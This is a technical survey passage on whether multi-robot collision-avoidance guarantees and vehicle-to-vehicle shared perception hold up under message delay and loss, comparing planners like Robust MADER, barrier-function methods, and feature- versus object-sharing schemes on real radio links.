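The robots that relied entirely on messages to avoid each other failed in 30 to 41% of real runs, though not always because of the radio. In every test where no robots collided with each other, they had another way to tell where their neighbours were.

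## Do collision-avoidance guarantees survive late and lost messages?

The Cambridge robots relied only on their training to avoid collisions. Some other methods come with a proof that robots will not collide, but the proof applies on a real network only if its conditions are met there. These conditions are clearest for trajectory planners, which do not learn. Each drone repeatedly plans where it will be at every moment, broadcasts that path, and treats the paths it receives as moving obstacles.

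A message containing a drone's plan stays useful longer than one containing its position, because the plan remains correct for as long as the drone follows it. Delay does harm only when a drone changes its plan and the others still have the old one.

### How a late plan defeats MADER

MADER, a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets each drone plan without waiting for the others. Kondo and colleagues, who later repaired it, describe each round of planning as three stages. The drone first optimizes a new path that avoids all the plans it has received. It then checks this path against any plans that arrived during the optimization. Finally, in a very short recheck, it looks for plans that arrived during the check. If any did, it starts over. Otherwise it broadcasts the new path and flies it.

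This is safe if messages arrive instantly, because the drone that publishes second always has the first one's plan. Suppose instead that every message takes 40 milliseconds. Drone A publishes a plan, and 10 milliseconds later drone B publishes one that crosses it. A's plan reaches B 30 milliseconds after B has committed to its own, and B's plan reaches A 50 milliseconds after A has committed to its own. The drones are now flying conflicting paths. Each will take the other's plan into account in its next round, but by then there may not be enough time or room to avoid a collision.

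A delay in A's plan does no harm if the plan arrives while B is still optimizing or checking, because B then finds the conflict. If the plan arrives during the recheck or later, the guarantee fails.

### How Robust MADER waits

Robust MADER postpones the commitment. A drone goes through these steps:

1. It optimizes and checks a new path, as in MADER.
2. It broadcasts the path as a tentative plan but keeps flying its old, committed plan.
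3. For a fixed period, the delay check, it compares the tentative plan with every plan that arrives.
4. If it finds a conflict, it drops the tentative plan and starts over. If not, it commits to the new plan and broadcasts that decision.

Until the decision arrives, the other drones avoid both of its plans, since it may end up flying either.

The proof requires only that the longest latency L is no longer than the delay check D. Suppose drone A publishes its tentative plan at time a, and drone B publishes at the same time or later, at time b. A's plan reaches B by a + L. Because a ≤ b and L ≤ D, this is no later than b + D, when B's delay check ends. B therefore has A's plan before committing to its own, and drops its own if the two conflict. Every collision involves some pair of drones, so the argument covers teams of any size.

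Kondo and colleagues prove the same thing by going through 12 cases, which differ in when A publishes and when B receives. Two of the cases can't occur if L ≤ D, and in the other ten, one of the drones detects the conflict in time. In one test flight, two drones published crossing plans only 10 milliseconds apart. Both found the conflict during their delay checks and kept their old plans.

The proof covers the drones' plans, so the guarantee also depends on the drones flying close to those plans and agreeing on where things are. In the test flights, an external camera system helped them estimate their positions, and each drone kept clear a box around itself that was typically 0.8 metres wide.

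### Simulated delays

Kondo and colleagues compared the planners in simulation. Ten drones started on a 10-metre-radius circle, and each swapped places with the drone opposite. They added a fixed delay to every message and set Robust MADER's delay check 75 milliseconds longer than that delay. The table shows how many of 100 runs had no collisions at each delay.

| Planner | No added delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
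|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MADER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MADER | 95 | 92 | 87 | 72 | 70 |
| EGO-Swarm | 34 | 27 | 27 | 48 | 29 |
| EDG-Team | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

MADER gets worse as the delay grows, as the argument above predicts. Delay probably also caused its five failures in the runs without added delay, because the simulation computer was too busy to deliver messages instantly.

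EGO-Swarm, in which each drone broadcasts its path at a fixed rate and the receivers check it on arrival, does not follow this pattern. It did badly even without added delay and best at 200 milliseconds, so delay alone can't explain its failures. One likely reason is that it weighs avoiding collisions against other goals, whereas MADER rules out conflicting paths. Speed also mattered. When Kondo and colleagues halved EGO-Swarm's speed limit in the earlier conference version of the study, which used different settings, the share of runs with a collision fell from 64% to 14% without added delay.

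EDG-Team assumes no delay but did almost as well as Robust MADER. However, when drones crowd together, it switches to a central planner that works out all their paths jointly, so it is not fully decentralized.

Robust MADER's safety measures slow its drones down. With ten moving obstacles and 50 milliseconds of added delay, they took 15.8 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with 10.5 seconds for MADER's. A drone that holds two plans at once takes up more space, and one that drops its new plan may have to stop. The proof rules out collisions but doesn't guarantee that the drones will reach their goals, and in two of the 500 runs in the table, Robust MADER's drones blocked each other permanently.

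### Flights outside the guarantee

Kondo and colleagues also made 22 flights with real drones, most with six drones. In five MADER flights using a Wi-Fi router, a separate safety mechanism detected seven potential collisions and steered the drones apart. Five Robust MADER flights over the same kind of network had no potential collisions. The Robust MADER drones stood still for 9.7 seconds of each one-minute flight on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for MADER, and covered 55 metres instead of 65.

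The other 12 flights used a mesh network, where the drones' radios communicated directly. Latency averaged 49.8 milliseconds but reached 483. The delay check lasted only 50 milliseconds, so the condition L ≤ D failed about 25% of the time, but no drones collided.

The logic of the proof helps explain this result, though the proof itself does not. If two drones publish conflicting plans at the same moment, only one of them has to detect the conflict to prevent a collision. Both plans go ahead only if both messages take longer than the delay check. If a quarter of messages are late, independently of each other, this happens in one case out of 16. A collision also requires the two paths to cross at the same time, which most pairs of paths don't. So collisions should be rare even outside the guarantee, though perhaps not as rare as this estimate suggests, because interference can delay messages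 in both directions at once.

A rare event may not occur in 12 flights of a minute or less. The guarantee would also have covered the case in which both messages are late and the paths cross.

In three of the mesh flights, a hardware fault kept one of the six drones from sending its plans, though it still received the others'. It avoided the other drones, and there were no collisions. But the other five couldn't check their new plans against the path this drone was already flying, so one of them might have committed to a plan that left it no collision-free path.

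A shorter delay check can reduce travel time, which gives designers a reason to choose one that is too short. In the simulations of the conference version, Kondo and colleagues also tried checks that covered only about 75% of the delays, and there were no collisions in 300 runs. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the shorter check cut the average travel time from 10.4 to 7.3 seconds. Covering the longest latency on the mesh network would have required a check of 483 milliseconds. At the highest speed in the flights, 5.8 metres per second, a drone would then travel 2.8 metres on its old plan before it could commit to a new one. Even that check might be too short on the next flight, because Wi-Fi has no upper limit on latency.

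### When the message never arrives

A lost message never arrives, so no delay check is long enough for it. Kondo and colleagues say that their method does not handle complete message loss. Software can resend lost messages, which turns loss into delay. The delay check then has to be long enough for all the attempts, and they may all fail.

Another planner, AsyncBVC (2022), guarantees safety under both delay and loss without knowing the longest latency. As Kondo and colleagues describe it, the method constrains each robot's future path by past separating planes. A separating plane is an imaginary wall between two robots, and each robot stays on its own side. A robot that receives no new messages can stay on its side of the old walls, which leaves it less room to move but keeps it safe.

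AsyncBVC also makes robots cautious, and can make them more so than Robust MADER does. Old walls may rule out paths that are now safe and, in a crowded space, leave a robot very little room. The guarantee also holds only at the separate points in time at which the planner checks the path. If these were a tenth of a second apart, a drone flying at 5 metres per second would move half a metre between checks. According to the conference version by Kondo and colleagues, AsyncBVC had been tested only in simulations with up to four robots. Robust MADER checks the whole path and has flown on real drones, but it depends on a latency limit that real networks don't provide.

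### A barrier function with old data

Learned policies usually have no plan to publish. They choose the next action from the current situation, so a proof of safety has to work from the robots' present positions. The usual tool is the control barrier function. For two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ that must stay at least a distance d apart, a simple one is

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖ − d

This is the gap that remains before the robots are too close. The robots must choose their actions so that

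rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In other words, they may approach each other at a speed of at most α times the remaining gap. With α = 1 per second and d = 0.5 metres, two robots 2.5 metres apart may close in at 2 metres per second. At 1 metre apart the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it is zero. The gap can shrink at most exponentially, as h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

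Both robots contribute to the closing speed, so they must share the limit. In a decentralized version that *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses for comparison, each robot takes responsibility for half of the condition. The halves add up to the full condition only if both robots use the same distance. Suppose the robots are 1 metre apart, so that each may contribute 0.25 metres per second. If each uses an old position that puts the other 0.5 metres too far away, each calculates a gap of 1 metre and allows itself 0.5 metres per second. Together they can then approach at twice the permitted speed, although both filters are working correctly.

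The remedy is a larger separation. Let robot 1 have a position q for robot 2 with message age A, and let v be robot 2's top speed. Robot 2 is then at most vA from q, the position error introduced at the start. Two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third, so

‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≥ ‖p₁ − q‖ − vA

Robot 1 can therefore be sure of the distance d only if it stays at least d + vA from the reported position. The barrier function becomes

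h_A = ‖p₁ − q‖ − d − vA

and as long as h_A is not negative, the true gap isn't either. If the message also contains robot 2's velocity, and a is its greatest possible acceleration, the extra separation for short ages falls to aA²/2. It still grows with age.

While no new message arrives, q stays the same and A increases by one second every second. If robot 1 stands still, h_A falls at the rate v. To meet the barrier condition, robot 1 must move away from q at a speed of at least v − αh_A, which rises to v as h_A falls to zero. Robot 1 is then backing away from a circle around q whose radius grows at v, robot 2's top speed. Eventually it will reach a wall or another robot, and no action will satisfy the condition. During the 50-second gap in the outdoor rover test, the radius would have grown by 25 metres, even at that rover's speed of 0.5 metres per second.

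No finite separation is enough for unlimited age, so at some point the robots need a different rule. The simplest is to stop, but this works only if everyone does it, since a moving robot can still hit a stationary one. Suppose every robot brakes once its information about a neighbour is older than A_max, and needs a distance s to come to rest. If the link fails in both directions, each robot travels at most vA_max + s after the last position measurement that got through. If they were at least

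d + 2(vA_max + s)

apart at that moment, they will not collide, however long the silence lasts. For robots with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, an age limit of 0.2 seconds, a braking distance of 0.3 metres and d = 0.5 metres, this comes to 1.7 metres. If only one direction fails, the robot that still receives messages can steer around the one that has stopped.

A quadrotor can hover and a warehouse robot can stand still, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at all. Vehicles that can't stop safely need a fallback that doesn't use the radio, such as their own sensors or lanes and altitudes agreed in advance.

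### What the GCBF+ theorem assumes

The simple barrier function above works for robots that can change speed instantly, but real robots can't. Two drones 2 metres apart that approach each other at 6 metres per second, and can each brake at 3 metres per second squared, together need 3 metres to stop, so they can no longer avoid a collision even though the gap between them is still positive. A valid barrier function has to be negative in such states, and is hard to write by hand for complicated machines. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, hand-written versions either were so cautious that many robots never reached their goals or required more acceleration than the robots could produce.

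GCBF+ instead learns the barrier function together with a policy that respects it, both as graph neural networks. The policy starts from a simple controller that steers toward the goal and learns to deviate from it only as much as safety requires. At run time, each robot needs only information about neighbours and obstacles within its sensing radius.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one such function can certify a team of any size. If every agent starts with h ≥ 0, and every agent's actions keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh, no agent ever collides. The theorem has several conditions that a radio link can break:

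- **Current states.** The function h depends on where the agent and its neighbours are now. The theorem has no term for message age.
- **Neighbours' actions.** How fast h changes depends on what the neighbours do as well. The robots don't exchange their actions, so the method relies on all of them following the same policy with correct information.
- **Smooth arrivals and departures.** A neighbour's influence on h has to fade to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, so that h doesn't jump when the neighbour enters or leaves. If a message carries the neighbour's state and gets lost, the neighbour can disappear from the calculation at any distance, including right next to the robot.

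The same thing happened in the Cambridge experiment when messages expired. Storing messages for longer would keep the neighbour in the calculation, but at an old position, which violates the first condition.

The neural approximation causes a separate problem, even with perfect communication. The theorem applies to a function that satisfies the condition in every possible state, but training penalizes violations only in sampled states. Training also relies on estimates of which states are safe in the long run. For most of the simulated robots, a state is labeled safe if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, about one second. With a horizon of only four steps, the trained policy was noticeably less safe.

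Researchers could in principle check the trained network against the condition, but Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, and did not do it. In their simulations, the network fell short of the theorem's guarantee. When a policy trained with only eight agents was run with more than 1,000, over 80% of them avoided all collisions. In less crowded tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98% reached their goals safely. These are good results for a learned policy, but a true barrier function with all the theorem's conditions met would give 100%, so at least one condition failed even with perfect information.

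The method also worked on real drones. Six small Crazyflie quadrotors swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, and in further tests the drones avoided obstacles and landed on moving ground robots. Each drone sent its position and velocity by radio to a laptop rather than directly to the other drones. One program on the laptop computed the commands for all of them 50 times a second and sent them back, so only the decision rule was decentralized in the first section's terms, not the computation or the network.

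The drones had a radio delay between measurement and command, and the laptop sent target states 50 milliseconds ahead. But all the policies ran in one program, so messages between drones could not get lost. The 32 trials are good evidence that the policy copes with real flight, though they do not test the network that a decentralized version would depend on.

### Learning to predict the neighbour

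In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) also prove a theorem for barrier functions that use only local information, and their theorem too assumes instant communication. To handle delayed messages, they add a predictor, a neural network that estimates where each neighbour is now.

Each message contains the sender's state, its last action and a time stamp. The receiver computes the message's age and passes it to the predictor along with the message's contents, and the policy uses the predicted position instead of the old one. Training all the networks at once failed, but for the simpler robot model, it worked to train the predictor and the policy in alternating phases, keeping one fixed while updating the other.

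In the simulations, ten disc-shaped robots cross a square workspace. Each message's delay is random, and the average delay is proportional to the number of robots in range, which is a rough model of contention. With the paper's middle setting and six robots in range, a message takes three steps on average, or 0.09 seconds. A robot at top speed covers about a third of the minimum safe distance in that time.

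For the simpler robot model, the policy trained with instant messages was safe in every test episode without delays. With delays, it had more collisions, and the predictor prevented many of them. For car-like robots, Ballotta and Talak identify prediction as a serious bottleneck. Safety also fell when they put more robots into the same space, partly because the delays became longer than those in training.

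The predictor improves the estimate but sets no limit on its error, so the theorem for instant communication does not apply. Each robot also discards messages above a certain age and ignores any neighbour with no recent messages, which is the opposite of what the expanding circle calls for. If no neighbours remain, the safety correction is zero and the robot drives straight toward its goal. In these simulations a silent robot was usually far away. On a real network it might be close by with a failed link, in which case the robot missing its messages should slow down or stop.

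### Bounds on the probability of safety

If latency has no upper limit and messages can get lost, a probabilistic guarantee is still possible. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) derives such a guarantee for a machine with a remote controller. Some measurements are lost, and the rest reach the controller after a fixed delay of τ steps. Some commands are also lost on the way back, in which case the machine repeats the previous one.

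The first step is to enlarge the state. It now includes the machine's recent states and commands, as far back as the delay reaches, so everything that the next step depends on is in one vector z. The certificate is a non-negative function B(z), which works like a danger score:

- B is at most η in every starting state.
- B is at least β in every unsafe state.
- B rises by at most c per step on average, taking noise and message loss into account.

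After T steps the average score is therefore at most η + cT. A non-negative quantity with a low average can't often be high, and a stronger version of this argument covers the whole period:

P(the system becomes unsafe within T steps) ≤ (η + cT) / β

The paper's example is an electrical circuit in which 7% of measurements and 10% of commands get lost and the delay is three steps. The computed values are η = 0.0228, β = 0.3131 and c = 0.0000763. The probability that the circuit becomes unsafe within 100 steps is therefore at most 0.097, so it stays safe with probability at least 0.9.

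The guarantee weakens with time because cT keeps growing. The circuit takes a step every 0.05 seconds, so 100 steps last 5 seconds. For 1,000 steps, the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.68, and after about 3,800 steps (a little over three minutes) it guarantees nothing. The circuit may well remain safe for much longer, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

The delay matters even more. In simulation, Akbarzadeh and colleagues saw no violations in 20 runs with delays of up to three steps, but with a delay of four steps, the same controller let the circuit enter the unsafe region. A designer could try to compute a new controller for the longer delay, but would have to know about that delay beforehand. As with Robust MADER, the proof covers only delays up to the limit chosen in the design.

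Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems*, extend the method to a class of nonlinear machines and make better use of each message. The controller sends the next several commands in one packet, and a buffer on the machine stores them. If the next packet gets lost, the machine uses the next stored command. If it runs out, it repeats the last one. For h stored commands and a loss probability p, the chance of losing h packets in a row at some point in T steps is at most

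(T − h + 2) × pʰ

With 40% loss, ten stored commands and 100 steps, the formula gives just under 1%. But it assumes losses are independent. On Lott and Honary's burst channel, with the same average loss, the chance of at least one run of ten losses is over 80%. The safety bound makes the same assumption, because it averages over the losses at each step as if earlier losses made no difference. A certificate for bursty losses would need to include the channel's condition in the state.

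Both certificates apply to one machine with one remote controller, not to a team of robots that exchange messages. Extending them to a team would take a lot of computation. The circuit has only two state variables and two inputs, but its enlarged state for a three-step delay has 30 entries. Ten robots with four state variables and two inputs each, treated as one machine, would need 420 entries, and the certificate would be a 420-by-420 matrix. This approach would also produce a central controller for the whole team.

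## Does shared perception between vehicles still help over real radio links?

The robots in the earlier experiments exchanged positions, plans or short learned vectors. Cars can also exchange what their sensors detect, so that one car can locate a vehicle hidden from it behind a lorry. This cooperative perception can require far more data than a position report, and the data helps only if it arrives before the scene has changed.

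### Raw data, features or objects

A car can share raw sensor data, usually laser scanner points, and leave the receiver to detect objects in the combined scan. It can instead share learned features, which a neural network produces by turning the scan into a grid seen from above, with a vector of numbers in each cell. The receiver merges this grid with its own before detecting objects. Or the car can detect objects itself and send a list of them, which *V2V4Real* (2023) describes as boxes with confidence scores.

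*CoSDH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on simulated traffic (the OPV2V dataset) and on recordings from real roads (DAIR-V2X). It measured average precision (AP), which is high only if a detector finds most real objects and reports few false ones. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least a set threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the box around a 4.5-metre car is x metres too far back, the overlap is (4.5 − x) / (4.5 + x), so a threshold of 0.5 allows an error of up to 1.5 metres and a threshold of 0.7 allows about 0.8 metres.

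The message sizes below follow from the published data rates at ten messages a second. The AP figures use the strict threshold.

| What each sender shares | Message size, simulated / real | AP, simulated | AP, real roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 67.2% | 55.5% |
| Raw laser points | 1,040 / 630 KB | 89.0% | 59.2% |
| Uncompressed features (V2X-ViT) | 33,000 / 24,000 KB | 89.9% | 57.6% |
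| Selected, compressed features (CoSDH) | 168 / 89 KB | 93.0% | 63.9% |
| Detected objects | About 2.5 KB | 87.2% | 50.5% |

Features take less data than raw laser points only after compression, although papers often describe them as a compromise between bulky raw data and compact object lists. Uncompressed features take over 30 times as much data as the laser points, because the grid holds numbers even for cells where the laser hit nothing. CoSDH, the method of Xu and colleagues, shortens each cell's vector, stores its numbers with less precision, and sends only cells that probably contain an object and that the receiver sees poorly. In one test on the simulated data, these steps cut the data rate from 1,155 to about 2 megabits per second (Mbps) with no loss of accuracy. CoSDH is a hybrid because it also sends the objects that the sender detected.

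Features do well in benchmarks because they preserve weak evidence. A distant car may return only a few laser points to each of two vehicles. Neither vehicle may be confident enough to include the car in its object list, but their merged features may be enough to detect it. *SafeCoop* (2025) points out that a vehicle receiving an object list also has little chance to correct the sender's mistakes. Besides being large, features require the vehicles to use the same feature network. According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), accuracy drops sharply if the networks differ, which could rule out sharing between manufacturers.

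Xu and colleagues tested their method with a total of 27 Mbps for all senders, which they considered a realistic limit. This is roughly the rated speed of an older Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio, and uncompressed features far exceed it. For drones, *Fleets Need a Context Plane* (2026) reports that sharing all features in one benchmark takes 13.1 megabytes per frame for the fleet, far more than a drone's wireless link can carry.

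### Three cars and a roadside unit

In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured what vehicle radios deliver while the vehicles record a scene. They fitted three cars and a traffic-light pole with laser scanners and commercial C-V2X radios, which use a standard derived from cellular technology but can transmit directly to each other. The cars also had cameras. The dataset covers 24 scenes at intersections, motorway ramps and car parks, with about 59,000 laser frames and 344,000 labelled boxes. Satellite time synchronised the clocks, and scans from different vehicles line up to within about 0.2 metres.

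In the radio tests, each unit tried to send 5 Mbps while receiving from the other three. Throughput varied as the cars moved and competed for the channel. Wu and colleagues then retrained six feature-sharing methods on the recordings and computed their accuracy with an unlimited network and with a simulated C-V2X network. No car detected objects live using data received by radio.

The table shows the results with three senders. AP is on a scale from 0 to 1 and is given first for the unlimited network, then for C-V2X. The throughput column is size divided by latency.

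| Method | Data per frame | Latency | Throughput | AP, lenient | AP, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30.0 MB | 107.4 s | 2.2 Mbps | 0.75 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.13 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.8 Mbps | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.9 Mbps | 0.78 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.34 |
| CoBEVT | 1.50 MB | 12.4 s | 1.0 Mbps | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.32 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 1.6 Mbps | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
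| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 1.6 Mbps | 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.41 |

CoSDH is the least accurate of the six methods at the lenient threshold when the network is unlimited, but the most accurate on C-V2X, because its messages are the smallest. Adding senders can lower accuracy on C-V2X. Going from only the roadside unit to three senders raises V2VNet's lenient score from 0.42 to 0.75 on the unlimited network, but lowers it from 0.33 to 0.23 on C-V2X. CoSDH's score on C-V2X still rises from 0.43 to 0.61.

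Whether sharing helps depends on which detector the lone car uses. With PointPillars, a fast and fairly simple detector, a single car scored 0.18 to 0.20 at the lenient threshold and 0.07 to 0.08 at the strict one. With SECOND, it scored 0.22 to 0.24 and 0.11 to 0.13. Every method in the table except V2VNet scored far higher than these single-car figures, even over C-V2X.

A single car using only its laser scanner did much better with a detector based on BEVFusion. It scored 0.56 and 0.31 when boxes were compared from above, and 0.38 and 0.21 when their height counted too. Wu and colleagues don't state which comparison their main results use. Over C-V2X, only CoSDH clearly beats this car if the boxes were compared from above, but every method except V2VNet does if height counted. Sharing with two other cars over an unlimited network raised the better detector's score from 0.56 to 0.84, but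 Wu and colleagues didn't test it over C-V2X.

Surprisingly, V2X-ViT scores 0.52 with information that is 10 seconds old. This is probably because most of the cars were parked or waiting, so an old message still described them correctly. Some of the advantage over PointPillars may also come from the rest of the model and its training. Running each model with its messages switched off would separate these effects.

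Wu and colleagues also had the cars send only the laser points inside the true boxes, which brought the traffic below the channel's capacity. A real car couldn't do this, because it doesn't know the true boxes. Even with this reduced traffic, the radios lost about 38% of packets, with an average latency of 31 milliseconds, and accuracy was lower than on a perfect link.

Losses at that rate would be serious for a large message. Wu and colleagues cut messages into pieces of 2,100 bytes, so one sender's CoSDH features take 29 pieces. If each piece is lost independently with probability 0.38, all 29 arrive about once in a million attempts. The receiver would have to work with incomplete features. *LR-V2X* (2026) presents a method for this case and tests it by applying packet loss to recorded scenes.

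### From kilobytes to metres

Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, start from the CoSDH row of the CooperScene results. Three senders together transmit 178.5 kilobytes per frame:

178,500 bytes × 8 / 1,600,000 bits per second ≈ 0.893 seconds

At ten frames a second, the features are eight full frames old when the receiver uses them. By then, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has moved 12.4 metres, almost three car lengths. On the 27 Mbps channel that Xu and colleagues assumed, the same data would take 53 milliseconds and the car would move 0.7 metres, just within the strict threshold.

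The longer latencies in the table come from larger messages and, for three of the methods, also from lower throughput. V2X-ViT took 10 seconds to send 1.01 megabytes at about 0.8 Mbps, while CoSDH sent its data at 1.6 Mbps. At 0.8 Mbps, CoSDH would have taken 1.8 seconds. V2X-ViT would therefore be over five times slower on an equal link, compared with 11 times slower in the table.

Throughput is 1.6 Mbps for every combination of senders with CoSDH and ERMVP, but ranges from 0.6 to 2.2 Mbps with the other four methods. Wu and colleagues therefore probably calculated the latencies of CoSDH and ERMVP from a fixed throughput. If so, those latencies leave out the contention seen in other results. For example, adding the roadside unit as a second sender doubled V2X-ViT's data but raised its latency from 1.3 to 9.2 seconds.

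At 1.6 Mbps, all the senders together can transmit only 20 kilobytes within one frame. CoSDH transmits nine times that much. The 5G link in Waterloo carried larger messages in time, but only from fixed roadside units to a cloud server.

### Sending only what changed

Yang and colleagues reduce the data by sending mainly the grid cells in which the receiver's information is wrong. The sender can identify these cells because it keeps a mirror, an exact copy of what the receiver currently holds. In their full method, Mirror-JEPA, each sender transmits a complete message once a second and a small update in each frame between. An update works as follows:

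1. Sender and receiver run the same prediction network on the same stored features. It shifts features to where they should be by now.
2. For each cell, the sender compares its current feature with three values the receiver could use without new data: the stored one, the predicted one, or zero for an empty cell.
3. If the prediction or zero is clearly closer than the other options, the sender marks the cell accordingly, which takes about one byte for a prediction.
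4. It then sends new features, at 12 bytes or more per cell, for the cells with the largest remaining errors until the byte limit is reached.

The next table gives results for CoSDH's detector at the strict threshold. A ghost is a false detection within 2 metres of a place that a vehicle left in the last 1.7 seconds.

| What the receiver gets | Data per frame | AP from above | AP in 3D | Ghosts |
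|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages, no delay | 106 KB | 47.0% | 23.8% | 467 |
| Full messages, eight frames late | 106 KB | 34.2% | 17.0% | 9,899 |
| Late messages plus changed cells | 112 KB | 44.6% | 22.6% | 6,086 |
| Mirror-JEPA | 15.3 KB | 45.3% | 21.9% | 664 |

Adding the changed cells to the late messages recovers about 80% of the accuracy lost to delay, for about 6% more data. The more common rule of sending the cells where the sender is most confident of an object recovers less than 5%. A confidently detected car may be standing still, so the old message already shows it in the right place. Mirror-JEPA recovers 87% of the loss when detection is measured from above and 72% when it is measured in 3D, with a seventh of the data.

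Prediction contributes less than the mirror does. Yang and colleagues measured Mirror-JEPA's improvement over a protocol that sends the same amount of data but has no mirror. A version with the mirror but no prediction achieved 75 to 94% of that improvement, depending on the measure. When the receiver filled in all the missing cells with unchecked predictions, AP on a small set of frames fell from 40.8% to 34.1%. In the paper's main example, the prediction failed on the moving car, so the senders had to transmit its new features.

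All these results come from recorded data and a modeled link rather than a live one. The model assigns the same delay to every message of the same type and leaves out computing time. Yang and colleagues' current software takes 126 milliseconds to choose the cells for one receiver, which is longer than a frame. The model also doesn't make the complete messages and the updates compete for the channel, although together they would exceed the 20-kilobyte limit in 34% of frames.

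Packet loss is a greater concern, because the mirror is exact only if the sender knows which messages arrived. Yang and colleagues did not test Mirror-JEPA with packet loss. The simpler scheme of late messages plus changed cells still recovered 62 to 65% of the lost accuracy at 20% packet loss. Wu and colleagues measured a loss rate about twice as high.

The replay may also underestimate the amount of data. CoSDH's decoder needs the compressed features of the surrounding 5-by-5 block to reconstruct one cell exactly, but the replay counts only the cell itself. Counting the blocks would raise the data for changed cells from 6% to 36% of a full message, which is too much to arrive within the same frame. But the comparison probably also assumes too long a delay for the late messages. They averaged 106 kilobytes in the replay, not 178.5, and some receivers had only one or two senders. Yang and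 colleagues estimate delays of three frames with two senders and seven with three. On their validation scenes, a three-frame delay already caused 63 to 80% of the loss seen at eight frames, so using shorter delays would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

### How much do object lists keep?

Object lists avoid most of these difficulties. Sending three lists of 2.5 kilobytes each takes about 38 milliseconds at 1.6 Mbps, and a car at 50 km/h moves about half a metre in that time. If the lists include speeds, the receiver can also move each box forward. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) notes that standards for such messages already exist, but that sharing objects usually gives the lowest accuracy of the three options.

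In simulation, sharing object lists instead of raw data can sacrifice little of the benefit. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, object lists kept 92% of the gain from raw data on OPV2V and 66% on V2XSim, another simulated dataset, at the strict threshold. On the real DAIR-V2X recordings, they kept only 17% at the lenient threshold, and at the strict threshold they did 5 points worse than sharing nothing.

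Xu and colleagues blame the merging rule, which accepts every box and can replace a car's own good box with another vehicle's poor one. CoSDH discards the sender's uncertain boxes and gives the rest less weight. Timing errors in the recordings probably contribute too. Wu and colleagues note that the sensors of different vehicles or roadside units in DAIR-V2X were 30 to 50 milliseconds out of sync. At 50 km/h, this shifts a box by 0.4 to 0.7 metres, most of the error the strict threshold allows.

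Object lists did much better in *V2X-Seq* (2023), which tested tracking on real roads. The tracking score falls with every missed object, false object and confusion between two objects, so it depends less on exact box positions. A car alone scored 39.3%. Object lists raised this to 53.2%, and raw data raised it to 56.0%. The lists therefore provided 83% of the gain from raw data while using only 3.3 kilobytes per second. Raw data that arrived 200 milliseconds late still scored 51.3%.

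The CooperScene results don't include a method that shares only objects, although that would be the natural comparison on a channel this narrow. A system can also switch between sharing features and sharing objects. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a roadside unit shares features of important areas, such as pedestrian crossings, when bandwidth is plentiful and switches to tracked objects when the channel is congested.

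### From detection to driving

A higher AP doesn't necessarily mean a car is safer. AP counts a parked car as much as one about to cross the receiver's path, and in Yang and colleagues' test set 72% of the labelled vehicles were moving at less than 2 metres per second. Detection with late features is much worse for moving objects. On the small set of frames mentioned above, AP was 31.0% for all objects but only 7.7% for moving ones. Sending the changed cells raised AP for moving objects to 20.7%. CooperScene labels only cars so far, so it can't show whether sharing helps a car notice a hidden pedestrian.

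Few studies test how shared perception affects a car's driving. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in the driving simulator CARLA, in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*. They kept only routes that the car completed without a violation when its perception was perfect, and they always placed a roadside unit close to the car. The published percentages correspond to 19 routes. The table shows the number of routes on which the car had a collision.

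| What the car used | Data on time | Data 0.5 to 1 second late |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 7 | 7 |
| Shared raw data | 5 | 6 |
| Shared features (F-Cooper) | 6 | 6 |
| Shared features (V2X-ViT) | 5 | 8 |
| Shared objects | 5 | 7 |

Differences of one or two routes could easily be chance. Across the four sharing systems, collisions occurred on 28% of routes with timely data and 36% with late data, compared with 37% for the car alone, so delay removed nearly all of the apparent benefit. In one case, the car slowed for a vehicle crossing an intersection when the data was on time, but when the data was late, it failed to detect the vehicle and collided with it.

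Guo and colleagues also counted perception errors in the last ten seconds of each run. When shared data arrived late, the odds of a violation rose by 14% for each object that the car had located correctly by itself but that sharing misplaced. The odds rose by only 1.5% for each object that the car had missed and sharing didn't reveal. These estimates are rough because there were so few routes, but they suggest that a shared error can be more dangerous than missing information. AP doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

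The driving test used the same delay range for every kind of data, which is unfair to object lists. On the C-V2X channel that Wu and colleagues measured, a delay of 0.5 to 1 second would be about right for CoSDH's features, far too short for V2X-ViT's, and more than ten times too long for object lists. A fairer test would give each message the delay its size would cause.

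## Do cooperative driving policies stay safe when messages fail?

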